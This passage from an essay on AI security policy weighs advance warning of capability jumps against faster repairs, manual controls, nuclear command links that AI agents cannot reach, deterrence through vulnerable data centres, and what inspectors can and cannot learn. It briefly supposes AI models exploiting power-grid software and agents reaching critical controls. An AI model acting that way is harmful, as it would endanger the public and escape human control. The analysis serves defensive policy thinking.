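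Protective measures depend less on advance warning of a jump. Suppose a new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power grid, and the operators need 120 days to install repairs. With 60 days' warning, the grid is exposed for the other 60. Doubling the warning or halving the repair time would close the gap, but faster repairs would also reduce the exposure if no warning came. Manual controls at power stations, nuclear command links that an AI agent can't reach, and vaccines and protective equipment stockpiled for an engineered disease would also help even without warning. A government can pay for all of these without its rival's consent, as it could with missile shelters.

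The parallel does not hold for the data centres themselves. Sheltering missiles could make both sides safer by reducing what either had to gain from striking first. The theory of mutual malfunction holds that deterrence works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, so a state that moved its chips underground might appear to be preparing a bid for dominance, though it might equally be trying to keep out thieves and saboteurs.

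### What a jump does not tell an observer

A sudden jump in AI capability does not by itself show that anyone is planning an attack. A bomber heading for another country has a target, but a model that suddenly becomes much better at biology may be used to help design drugs. Inspectors could measure the model's abilities perfectly without learning what its owner intended to do with them. The owner might not have a plan yet, because developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.

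The false-alarm problem also differs for AI because large advances, unlike nuclear attacks, now happen several times a year. An alarm about one will usually be correct but require no emergency response. A seven-point rise in a new model's score would not be enough to justify sabotaging a data centre, or even urgently alerting a president, so inspectors would have to say which ability had improved and whose defences it threatened.

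Governments would normally have longer to think than they would with a missile in the air. A developer needs time to turn a new ability into a working weapon or a campaign of cyberattacks, and rivals can use that time to repair their systems, ask questions or build a similar model. But if each government treats news of the other's progress as a reason to speed up its own development, better inspection could make the race faster, even if both wanted only to avoid being surprised.
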